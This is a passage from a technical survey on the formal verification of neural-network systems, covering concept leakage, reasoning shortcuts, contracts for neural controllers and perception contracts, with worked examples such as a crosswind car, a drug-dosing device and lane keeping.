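Most concept layers pass on soft concepts, which are scores such as 0.93, rather than hard concepts, which are only "yes" or "no". Concept leakage means that the layer carries information beyond the concepts it is supposed to represent. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

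I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the correct answer, c the hard concepts, ĉ the soft ones, and H the remaining uncertainty about y. Leakage is zero if the exact scores reveal nothing more about the answer to somebody who already knows the hard concepts.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) demonstrated leakage using two concepts that were absent from every image. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to output the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always "no". They froze this network and trained a second one to predict whether the digit was odd or even from the two concept scores. Half the digits were odd, so the concepts themselves allowed only 50% accuracy, but the second network reached 69%. The scores varied slightly from image to image,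 roughly following the main direction in which the images differed. An image's position along that direction is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained this network before introducing the odd-or-even task, so its training did not reward leakage. Training both parts together does reward it. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the concept layer had values for only two of them. Mahinpei and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Using the true hard values of the two concepts, a network scored 0.875, which is the best those values allow. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so information about the missing concept must have passed through the other two. Hard concepts reduce leakage but do not remove it, since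 even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts carried more information about the digit images than expected.

Leakage doesn't make an assume-guarantee proof unsound. If a solver proves the second step for all scores above 0.9 when a concept is present and below 0.1 when it is absent, the proof covers any extra information encoded within those ranges. But the proof is likely to fail for a leaky network, because M2 can give different answers for scores that stand for the same concepts. In the odd-or-even example, every image has the same hard concepts, so no condition on those concepts could imply the right answer.

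### Training against leakage

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows from the training objective, which rewards each value in the concept layer for making its concept predictable but does not penalise it for carrying other information. In the extreme, a single value could encode the entire image and still meet the objective.

Their remedy adds the missing penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the corresponding value towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, whatever else the image contains. To test the remedy, they left some features of each dataset out of the concept layer and measured how much the layer's values reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the concept labels already did. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with the strictest version of the remedy.

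| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strictest | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On Shapes3D, the task is to identify an object's shape, but the concepts cover only features such as its colour and size, which provide almost no information about shape. The ordinary model still identified the shape every time. For that model, the second step of the proof is false because two images with identical concepts can require different answers. The strict version lost nearly all its accuracy because it could use only the concepts. Almudévar and colleagues say this loss should not count against the method because it shows that the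 predictions depend less on unnamed information.

The leakage measurement can also miss task-relevant information. With the mildest penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5% but task accuracy stayed at 100%. The measurement covered the colours of the floor and walls, so information about the shape must still have been getting through. On CIFAR-10, even the strictest penalty removed little leakage and lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

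*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects to treating all leakage as a fault, because real concept sets are usually incomplete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" may be unable to recognise reptiles unless some other value carries that information. On the bird dataset, models that limit leakage lost more accuracy as concepts were removed. The paper proposes permitting "benign" leakage and training the model to give the right answer when a person sets every concept to its true value.

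This training objective resembles the second step of the proof, and ordinary models can fail it. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts by hand sometimes increased an ordinary model's errors. Even good average performance with corrected concepts doesn't prove that M2 is right for every permitted set of scores. If the concepts are incomplete, no such proof can exist, and the contract doesn't cover the accuracy gained from leakage.

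### Concepts added after training

Engineers often lack concept labels for their own images, so they add a concept layer to an already trained network using labels from another dataset or a vision-language model. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether such layers represent the concepts they name. On CIFAR-100, models that used the learned concepts were only marginally more accurate than models that replaced them with the same number of random directions in the network's hidden values. Enough random directions preserve most of the information in the hidden values, and the final classifier can learn to recover it.

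Schmalwasser and colleagues then used synthetic images of single objects with known shapes, colours and textures, which form 36 classes. They compared each model's trained final classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with trained classifier | Accuracy with correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
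| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |

With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did little better than the 3% or so expected from guessing. The trained classifier had learned to interpret the wrong concepts, so its perfect accuracy concealed the problem. If an engineer proved the correct rule and attached it to this concept layer, the proof of the second step would be valid, but the system would almost always fail.

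The last row shows that random labelling errors do little harm because they average out during training, but systematic errors, such as labelling every picture of water as containing a boat, do not average out. Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a warning sign for when concept labels from one dataset will transfer poorly to another, and it requires no concept labels for the new images. The more easily a simple classifier can tell the two sets of images apart, the worse the concepts transfer, with a correlation above 0.9.

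### Right answers from wrong symbols

A fixed rule prevents M2 from learning to interpret wrong concepts, but M1 can still learn them. Neuro-symbolic systems often train M1 only on final answers, without symbol labels. A reasoning shortcut occurs when M1 learns symbols with the wrong meaning that still lead to the right answers.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example with the digits 0 to 3. The only training data are that a 0 and a 3 add up to 3, and that a 1 and a 2 add up to 3. A network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 gets both sums right, but if it is later given a 0 and a 1, it outputs 2. The addition rule is correct throughout, so a proof about the rule would not reveal the error.

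If each digit must have a different label, eight labellings fit this training data, and only one of them is intended. The images of 0 can receive any of the four labels, which fixes the label for 3, and the remaining two labels can go to 1 and 2 in either order.

The same thing can happen with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose "red light" symbol also switches on for pedestrians. The car stops correctly under this rule, but if engineers add an exception that lets it proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, it may drive on with people in the road. Marconato and colleagues point out that such errors undermine formal verification too. A proof that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on does not guarantee that it stops for pedestrians if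 the symbol means something else.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on handwritten digits in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They used DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system that receives the correct rule in advance, and scored its answers and symbols on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. The system scored 0.98 for answers and 0.99 for symbols when adding two digits, but 0.99 for answers and 0.43 for symbols when determining only whether the sum was odd or even. A network can solve the second task by reading every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0.

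### When training data fix the meaning

Bortolotti and colleagues proved a theorem about when training must produce the intended concepts, even if the model also learns the rule. In that case the concepts are identifiable. The theorem requires that:

- each image determines its true concepts, and the true concepts determine the answer;
- M2 never becomes more confident in an answer because M1 is undecided between concepts that lead to different answers;
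- no unintended combination of a fixed relabelling and a fixed rule gives the right answer for every combination of concepts in the training data.

Under these conditions, every model that fits the training distribution as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule. The concepts may appear in a different order or under different names, but M2 compensates for this.

The last condition is hard to meet. The odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4 has 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns the rule. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit, which real training only approximates, so it does not guarantee that a given trained network reads a given image correctly.

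Takemura and colleagues show how to check for shortcuts before training when the rules are known. They write the rules as constraints on how labels can be assigned to the network's outputs, exclude the intended assignment, and use a logic solver to search for another that satisfies the constraints. If there is none, the constraints permit only the intended assignment. The problem is coNP-complete, so the check could take exponential time in the worst case, but it took about half a second or less on eight benchmarks with up to 21 outputs.

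When Takemura and colleagues required a different label for each output, they found no shortcuts in two of the benchmarks, both arithmetic with handwritten digits. Two others had one shortcut each, and two visual logic puzzles had thousands. The solver stopped counting at its limit of 10,000 for the two driving benchmarks, so they may have many more. However, Takemura and colleagues used only a few synthetic examples for each puzzle and driving task, and a full training set might rule out some of these shortcuts.

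Fixing the meaning of some outputs directly can remove shortcuts. In the example with digits 0 to 3, fixing the label for 1 leaves two possible assignments, and fixing the label for 0 as well leaves only the intended one. For BDD-OIA, one of the driving benchmarks, the repair procedure had to fix all 21 outputs, so engineers could not rely on the rules to determine the meaning of any of them. On the other driving benchmark, the procedure failed to remove the shortcuts within 100 steps.

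In practice, fixing an output's meaning requires concept supervision, or training M1 on images people have labelled with the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on the odd-or-even task with a model that also learned its rule. They trained it without any pairs that had an even digit first and an odd digit second, then tested it on those pairs.

| Supervision | F1 for answers, familiar pairs | F1 for answers, new pairs |
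|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Concept labels and examples of the rule | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Supervision lowered the score on familiar pairs by only 0.02, so its main drawback is the labelling. Concept labels alone were not enough, because M2 could still learn a rule that worked only on the pairs it had seen. An engineer who writes and verifies M2 by hand avoids this problem but still needs labels for M1.

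### What verifiers have proved across the boundary

Researchers have verified complete neuro-symbolic systems, but for properties that do not require the missing first step. Earlier tools, such as Vehicle (Daggitt and colleagues, 2024), translate a network and the program that uses it into a single formula for a solver. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) extends verification to systems that reason with probabilities. It proves a form of local robustness, in which small changes to an image do not change the system's conclusion.

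One of their examples uses two networks that process the same dashcam image. The first outputs the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and the second outputs the probabilities of accelerating and braking. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and to do exactly one of braking and accelerating. Manginas and colleagues compile these rules into arithmetic:

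P(rules hold) = (1 − car) · (1 − red) · accelerate + brake.

They attach this formula to the networks' outputs, so an ordinary verifier can bound the result. An image passes if P stays above 0.5 for every permitted change to its pixels.

For example, suppose the verifier shows that, for all small changes to one image, "car" is at most 0.1, "red" is at most 0.2, "accelerate" lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and "brake" lies between 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges form a box at the cut between the networks and the rules. The lowest value of P they allow is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.604, so the image passes. Like other boxes, this one loses some precision, because it ignores the fact that "accelerate" and "brake" always sum to 1. Using that fact would raise the bound to 0.748.

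For n symbols, finding the exact minimum over such a box can require checking all 2ⁿ combinations of upper and lower limits. Manginas and colleagues therefore compared an exact solver with fast interval arithmetic on adding handwritten digits. With pixel changes of up to 0.001, both methods proved robustness for 90.6% of sums of two digits. For sums of five digits, the exact solver proved it for 78.3% and interval arithmetic for 76.7%. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact solver finished no sums of five digits in 72 hours, while interval arithmetic completed the whole test set.

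On real dashcam images, the proofs took about 0.09 seconds each but covered only tiny changes to pixel values. They succeeded for 96.8% of images with changes of up to 0.00001, 82.6% with 0.0001, 6.2% with 0.0005 and none with 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph. The networks may still be robust where the proofs failed, because interval arithmetic is incomplete. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks for verification would allow much larger changes.

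In these proofs, "red light" means whatever the first network outputs. If that network misses a real red light and the second network accelerates, then "red" and "car" are near 0, "accelerate" is near 1, and P is near 1. The rules hold even though the car drives through the light. The proof guarantees that the two networks' outputs stay consistent under small changes to the image. The evidence that the first network detects real red lights and cars is its 97.2% accuracy on labelled test images.

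## Contracts around a whole network with measurable inputs

Some networks take a measured quantity as input, such as a distance or a drug concentration, and output another, such as a change in speed. Engineers can write a contract around the whole network in physical units, without having to define something like a red light in pixels. Assume-guarantee reasoning then works much as it does for ordinary software.

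Most networks of this kind are controllers, which compute a machine's actions. They are often small enough for a verifier to analyse whole, so the main difficulty is proving that the closed loop stays safe however long it runs.

### Two separate proofs

Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write such a system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it and W is the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole system, they look for a property ψ of the network alone such that:

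- ψ(N) is true;
- for every function f, if ψ(f) is true, then Φ(W(S(f))) is true.

A network verifier proves the first statement from the network's weights, without a model of the physical world. People prove the second in an interactive theorem prover such as Agda, which checks their proof.

The second proof covers every function that satisfies ψ, so it doesn't refer to the network's weights. If engineers retrain the network, they only need to prove ψ again. The theorem prover also doesn't have to load the network, which matters because theorem provers handle large networks badly. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a theorem prover had a few hundred neurons.

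### The crosswind car

Daggitt and colleagues take their main example from a 1990 paper by Boyer, Green and Moore and replace the hand-written controller with a network. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The car must always stay within 3 metres of the centre line.

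Let p be the car's position, v its sideways velocity and w the wind speed, with a prime marking the values one step later. Let e and e′ be the sensor errors in the previous and current readings, so x₁ = p + e and x₀ = p′ + e′. Each step follows these equations:

w′ = w + wind shift

p′ = p + v + w′

v′ = v + N(x₀, x₁)

The contract ψ is:

if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

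It requires the network to stay within 1.25 of the formula x₁ − 2x₀, which would itself be a safe controller. The formula equals −x₀ − (x₀ − x₁), so it counteracts both the car's distance from the centre and its latest sideways movement. For example, if the reading changes from 0 to 1, the network must return a value between −3.25 and −0.75.

The proof that ψ keeps the car on the road is an induction. Suppose that at some step

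|p| < 3 and |p + v + w| < 2.

Both conditions hold at the start if the car is at rest on the centre line and there is no wind. The next position p′ is p + v + w plus the wind shift, so |p′| < 2 + 1 = 3 and the car is still on the road. Both positions are within 3 metres of the centre and the sensor errors are at most 0.25, so both readings lie within ±3.25, the network's assumption holds, and we can use its guarantee.

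We still have to show that |p′ + v′ + w′| < 2. Because v + w′ = p′ − p,

p′ + v′ + w′ = 2p′ − p + N(x₀, x₁) = (N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁) − 2e′ + e.

By ψ, the part in brackets has magnitude less than 1.25. The sensor errors add at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the total stays below 2. Both conditions hold again after the step, and therefore after every later step.

This argument is valid because each step relies only on earlier ones, as with the circular rules for parallel components. It looks circular because the network's contract assumes readings in the permitted range, and the readings stay in that range only if the network meets its contract.

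The hard part is finding the right conditions. "The car is on the road" would not be enough for the induction, because a car 2.9 metres from the centre and moving quickly outwards is still on the road but about to leave it. The bound on p + v + w excludes such states.

### Connecting the verifier to the theorem prover

The contract is in metres, but the car's network takes readings rescaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1]. The verifier's query must therefore use scaled numbers, while the safety proof uses metres. An engineer who writes both versions of the contract by hand may prove two different properties. The 2024 paper calls the difficulty of linking the two proofs the "embedding gap" and introduces a language, Vehicle, to bridge it. The engineer writes ψ once, in metres, and Vehicle translates it for each tool.

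Vehicle sends the verifier Marabou two queries, one for each side of the absolute value. Let a and b be the scaled versions of x₀ and x₁, and y the network's output. For the first query, Marabou searches for a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625 such that y + 16a − 8b ≥ 5.25. For the second, it searches the same range for values such that y + 16a − 8b ≤ 2.75. If neither search succeeds, ψ is true. If one does, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into metres. Vehicle can also turn ψ into a penalty for use in training, which makes the network more likely to satisfy ψ but doesn't guarantee it.

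Vehicle gives the theorem prover N as an unknown function and ψ as an axiom or an explicit assumption. The 2026 version supports Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in all four.

The theorem prover therefore checks the induction but assumes ψ(N). If there is a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation, the theorem may be false for the real network. The 2024 paper reports machine-checked proofs that the translation into verifier queries is sound, but none for the export to theorem provers. Vehicle also treats the network's numbers as exact, although the running network rounds them.

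Another risk is that somebody retrains the network and keeps the old axiom. Vehicle stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network's file, and uses it to detect changes to the file when working with Agda and Rocq. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions lack this check. Proofs would depend less on trusting the verifier if it supplied proof certificates that the theorem prover could check. Imandra already has a checker for such certificates, but Vehicle doesn't use it yet.

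### A drug-dosing device

Daggitt and colleagues also verified a system that changes continuously, a device that administers the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes the drug's concentration in the patient's blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns the next dose. The concentration must never exceed a limit C_safe.

A standard model gives the concentration at time t after a single dose D:

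C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

V is the volume of blood, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The concentration rises to a peak at time ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The contract ψ requires that

current concentration + peak concentration from the new dose ≤ C_safe.

With the patient values that Daggitt and colleagues used in Rocq, a dose D raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415 · D. If the current concentration is 10 and the limit is 30, the network may prescribe a dose of at most about 480.

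The safety proof is an induction on the number of doses. It requires doses to be at least as far apart as the time a dose takes to peak, so every earlier dose is past its peak when the next one arrives. From then on, the earlier doses contribute no more than they do at that moment, and the new dose contributes no more than its peak. By ψ, the total stays within the limit. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines, partly because it involves derivatives and exponentials.

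Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons to satisfy the contract and verified it with Marabou. They had to adapt the contract because of how Marabou handles strict inequalities. The version exported to Rocq requires only that the network return a dose below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit. This is slightly weaker than ψ, since such a dose could push a concentration of exactly 30 over the limit by about 0.00004.

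The excess is negligible in practice, but the proof has larger limitations. The model represents the body as a single volume of blood, and the training data were simulated. The contract also rules out only overdoses, so a network that never prescribed any drug would satisfy it.

### Deriving the contract from a safe strategy

In both examples, people worked out ψ by hand. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) derive it from an existing safety proof. They start with a control envelope, which specifies which actions are safe in each state. For a car following another, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations if the distance and relative speed meet certain conditions. A learned controller can choose among the permitted actions to save energy or give a smoother ride.

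Experts prove the envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, which can express both a program's decisions and the differential equations of physical motion. The proof uses an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves while the controller follows the envelope. An existing method, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that says which actions are permitted in a given state. The network's contract is then:

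for every state in the invariant, the network chooses an action that the envelope permits.

Any network that satisfies this contract inherits the envelope's safety guarantee for unlimited time. Engineers can reuse published envelopes for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance.

These contracts are usually nonlinear because they reflect the laws of motion, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool approximates the nonlinear conditions with linear ones, runs a standard verifier and checks any apparent counterexamples exactly. It also groups cases that share the same inputs. In their aircraft example, a simple rewriting of the contract could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while their method produced about 19,000.

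Teuber and colleagues applied their method to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Each network has 270 hidden neurons, and the system chooses among the networks according to its previous advisory. The researchers ran one check for each of eight previous advisories, covering encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. They proved the networks safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend", and found violations after the other six. Each check took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours. For each failure, the tool found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples.

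In one counterexample, the previous advice was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network told the pilot to descend at that rate. Six seconds later, the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Such examples matter because ψ is sufficient but not necessary for safety, so a controller might violate it by leaving the envelope and still avoid an accident.

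The two proofs do not cover cases where the network reports no conflict, and a less exhaustive search found counterexamples for both when the other aircraft was not flying level. A separate airship experiment shows why such proofs are still useful. The airship's controller performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

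The 2026 Vehicle paper, which Teuber co-wrote, points out that these proofs rely on a pen-and-paper argument to connect the verifier's result to the proof about the physical system. Vehicle automates that connection, but Marabou accepts only linear conditions, and Vehicle does not yet support the nonlinear verifiers that the aircraft contract would need.

### Proofs with a time limit

Reachability tools analyse the whole closed loop without a separate contract for the network. They start from a set of possible states, compute an over-approximation of the states one step later, and repeat. This requires much less human insight than finding an invariant, but the approximation error accumulates with each step, and the guarantee covers only the steps computed.

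*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 benchmarks that lasted from 0.4 to 40 seconds. None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons. CORA settled 21 of the 23 cases it attempted, proving 14 and refuting 7, although one proof covered a smaller set of starting states than the benchmark specified.

In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front suddenly slows down. All four tools proved that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds, and each took at most 3.2 seconds. One of them, immrax, assumed that the network acts continuously instead of ten times per second.

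Other benchmarks showed how quickly errors can accumulate. CORA took 33 seconds to verify that a quadrotor reaches a given height. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, while JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. No tool solved the 40-second spacecraft docking benchmark. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its over-approximation grew too large to prove anything. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the benchmark's nonlinear speed limit.

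A reachability proof over 5 seconds doesn't cover any later time, whereas the crosswind proof covers all time by analysing a single step. But reachability tools can analyse a new controller without an invariant. They can also confirm a fault by following a single unsafe run, whereas a failed induction may only mean that the chosen invariant was wrong.

### Systems with several networks

When a system contains several networks, engineers can give each one its own contract. Naik and Nuzzo (2020) introduced robustness contracts for such systems in *Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their framework generalises several earlier notions of robustness and applies to both perception and control networks. For one class of these contracts, they give a sound and complete algorithm for checking whether a network satisfies them.

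*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the task into stages, or modes. A simulated racing car must complete any track built from five types of segment: straights, and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The car measures its distance from the walls with laser beams (lidar). One network handles straights and 90-degree turns, another handles 120-degree turns, and further networks select between them. For left turns, the car mirrors the lidar readings and the steering.

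The contract for each segment consists of an entry region and an exit region, which are boxes of permitted positions, headings and speeds. The proof has to show two things:

- from anywhere in a segment's entry region, the car reaches its exit region without hitting a wall;
- the exit region of every segment fits inside the entry region of every segment that could follow.

Together, these show that the car safely completes any sequence of segments. A reachability tool proves the first part for each turn, so its errors accumulate only over one segment. Straights can be arbitrarily long, so they need a separate induction, which shows that the car keeps returning to the same narrow range of positions and headings.

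The contracts describe the car at the start and end of a segment, and no network needs an input-output contract like ψ. Ivanov and colleagues argue that finding such a contract is hard in general, because it is essentially the same as finding an invariant for the closed loop.

They found the regions automatically by fitting boxes to simulated runs, then enlarged them slightly to allow for the verifier's imprecision. The fitted entry region was only 8 centimetres wide on a track 1.5 metres wide, and the car's heading had to be within about a quarter of a degree of straight. They had to retrain the controllers three or four times, with different rewards, before the proof succeeded.

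The proof took about 36,500 hours of computation, spread across an 80-core machine. Ivanov and colleagues split the entry region of each of the four turns into 1,000 pieces, and a piece took 5.8 to 12.2 hours on average, depending on the turn. The networks accounted for only about 5% of the total time. Much of the difficulty came from the lidar, because a beam can hit different walls from different positions, and the verifier has to treat each case separately. To limit the number of cases, the team used 21 beams instead of the 1,081 in a full scan.

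Delays in switching between segments also made the proof harder. The controller acts ten times per second, so the car can travel up to about a quarter of a metre into a new segment before the controller responds. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, each turn needed only 20 pieces, and each piece took two to three hours.

The networks that select a controller can make mistakes, since a sharp turn can look like a straight section from far away. The proof therefore analyses the car with all its networks together, including cases where they select the wrong controller. Dividing the task also made training easier. The combined controllers, with 64 neurons per layer, completed a lap of the test track, while single networks with up to 256 neurons per layer never did.

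These results apply to a simulated car. Each simulated lidar beam returns the distance to the nearest wall, up to 5 metres, so the network's inputs can be calculated from the car's position and heading using geometry. There is no comparable formula for the pixels of a camera image.

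## Perception contracts as bounds on estimation error

A camera's image s(x, e) depends on the machine's true state x and on its surroundings e, such as the light, the weather and the road surface. The perception software h turns the image into an estimate, h(s(x, e)). Engineers have the code for h but, as with the taxiing aircraft's camera, no formula for s, so they can't state in terms of pixels that the estimate is right.

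Synthetic 3D scenes are an exception because a rendering algorithm can compute a set of images from a whole region of positions, which no algorithm can do for real roads and runways. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues verify camera-based systems in such scenes.

A perception contract avoids pixels by again treating the camera and the network as one component. It is a function M that gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of allowed estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

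- Conformance: for every relevant state x and every environment e in a chosen range, h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the closed loop stays safe even if the estimate at each step can be anything in M(x).

If both hold, the real system is safe. The crosswind proof used a simple contract of this kind. It assumed that the sensor's error was at most 0.25, so for a car at position p, M(p) was the range from p − 0.25 to p + 0.25. A manufacturer can state such a limit for a distance sensor, but a trained network comes without one.

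Enlarging M(x) makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder to prove. Correctness concerns only the controller and the physical motion, so engineers can prove it with ordinary tools. To measure conformance, they collect images whose true state they know from a simulator or accurate position sensors, and count how often the estimate lies in M(x).

### Letting the safety proof set the size

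Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, fit the centre of M(x) to data and then make the set as large as safety permits. They divide the states into cells X₁, …, X_N. For x in cell Xᵢ, the contract is

M(x) = { z : ‖z − (Aᵢ m*(x) + bᵢ)‖ ≤ rᵢ }.

Here z is an estimate and m*(x) is the true value that the network should output. The matrix Aᵢ and the vector bᵢ come from linear regression on pairs of true and estimated values, so they capture systematic errors, such as always placing the car too far left. The radius rᵢ comes from the controller and the equations of motion. An estimate is unsafe if it would make the controller break the safety condition at the next step. A solver searches the cell for the unsafe estimate closest to the centre, and rᵢ is slightly less than the distance between the two.

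For example, suppose a car is p metres from the lane centre and a controller moves it sideways by half the estimated distance z, so its next position is p − z/2. The car must never get further from the lane centre, which for positive p means that z must lie between 0 and 4p. Suppose the network tends to underestimate distances by a fifth, so the regression gives 0.8p as the centre of M(p). In the cell where p lies between 1 and 2, the unsafe estimates closest to 0.8p are those just below 0. The gap is smallest at p = 1, where it is 0.8, so the radius is 0.8 and M(p) runs from 0.8p − 0.8 to 0.8p + 0.8.

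Smaller cells allow larger radii, because the state that tolerates the least estimation error limits the radius for its whole cell. If we split this cell in half, the half with p above 1.5 gets a radius of 1.2. A cell that contains p = 0 gets a radius of 0, because a car exactly on the centre line stays there only if the estimate is exactly right.

### The lane-keeping study

Hsieh and colleagues applied this method to a simulated electric car in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in each image, and other software converts them into the car's distance from the lane centre, d, and its heading relative to the lane, ψ. A standard controller then computes the steering angle. The cells cover positions within 1.2 metres of the lane centre and headings within 15 degrees of the lane's direction.

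The safety condition was that the combined error √(d² + ψ²), with d in metres and ψ in radians, never increases. Under this condition, a car that starts within these limits stays within about 1.23 metres of the lane's centre, which is 2 metres from the edge. Computing the contract with 160 cells took 18 minutes. Hsieh and colleagues then replaced the camera and LaneNet with M in the system's C code and used the program verifier CBMC to confirm that the code also meets the condition. This check covers details that the mathematical model leaves out, such as how the program avoids dividing by zero.

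So correctness is proved. For conformance, they generated at least 300 test images per cell, with two, four or six lanes and in daylight or at dawn. They call the share of estimates that lie in M(x) the precision. If the measured precision over N images is p̂, the true precision p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the true precision refers to images drawn in the same way. With 300 images and 90% confidence, the margin is 0.062.

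In the finest grid, precision exceeded 90% in several cells but was very low around the lane centre, for the same reason that the radius is 0 at p = 0 in the example. In some of these cells, even the centre of M(x) was unsafe, so M(x) was empty and the contract allowed no estimate. The low precision there does not mean that the car is in danger, since it is centred and pointing along the lane. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the combined error stay below 1.27, the failures near the centre disappeared. The remaining failures were in dangerous states, where the car was far to one side and pointing further out.

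The choice of safety condition therefore affects how well the same network appears to perform. An earlier version of the study, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), compared three safety conditions, each requiring a different measure of error not to increase. Precision was low in a band along the lane centre when the condition used distance alone, but only in a spot around zero when it used the combined error. The pattern was similar for a farm robot that follows crop rows, with a different network and different equations of motion.

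Hsieh and colleagues warn that precision is not the probability that the car is safe. They sampled states and environments uniformly, but a car on the road does not encounter them uniformly. The controller also acts ten times per second, so at 90% precision about one estimate per second lies outside the contract. A single violation need not cause an accident, but the proof does not cover what happens after it.

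### Learning the contract as a formula

A contract that confines estimates to a ball can exclude harmless errors. In the example with p = 1, every estimate from 0 to 4 is safe, but M(p) allows only those up to 1.6. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) instead learn the contract as a logical formula that relates true values to estimates.

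Their method resembles the learning procedure that Cobleigh and colleagues developed for software. The learner starts with pairs of true and estimated values that the real perception produced and that keep the system safe, and builds a decision tree that accepts all of them. A solver then looks for a pair that the tree accepts but that would make the controller break the safety condition. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it as a negative example and builds a new tree.

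For one region of the lane-keeping problem, the result was:

- if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415;
- otherwise, θ + ψ < 0.132.

Here y and θ are the car's true position and heading, and d and ψ are now the estimates. Under the paper's sign convention, exact estimates satisfy d = −y and ψ = −θ. So θ + ψ is the heading error, and y + θ + d + ψ is the sum of the distance and heading errors. Exact estimates satisfy the contract because both sums are then 0. Neither sum has a lower limit, probably because errors in that direction make the car steer harder back towards the centre. A ball could not express such a one-sided limit.

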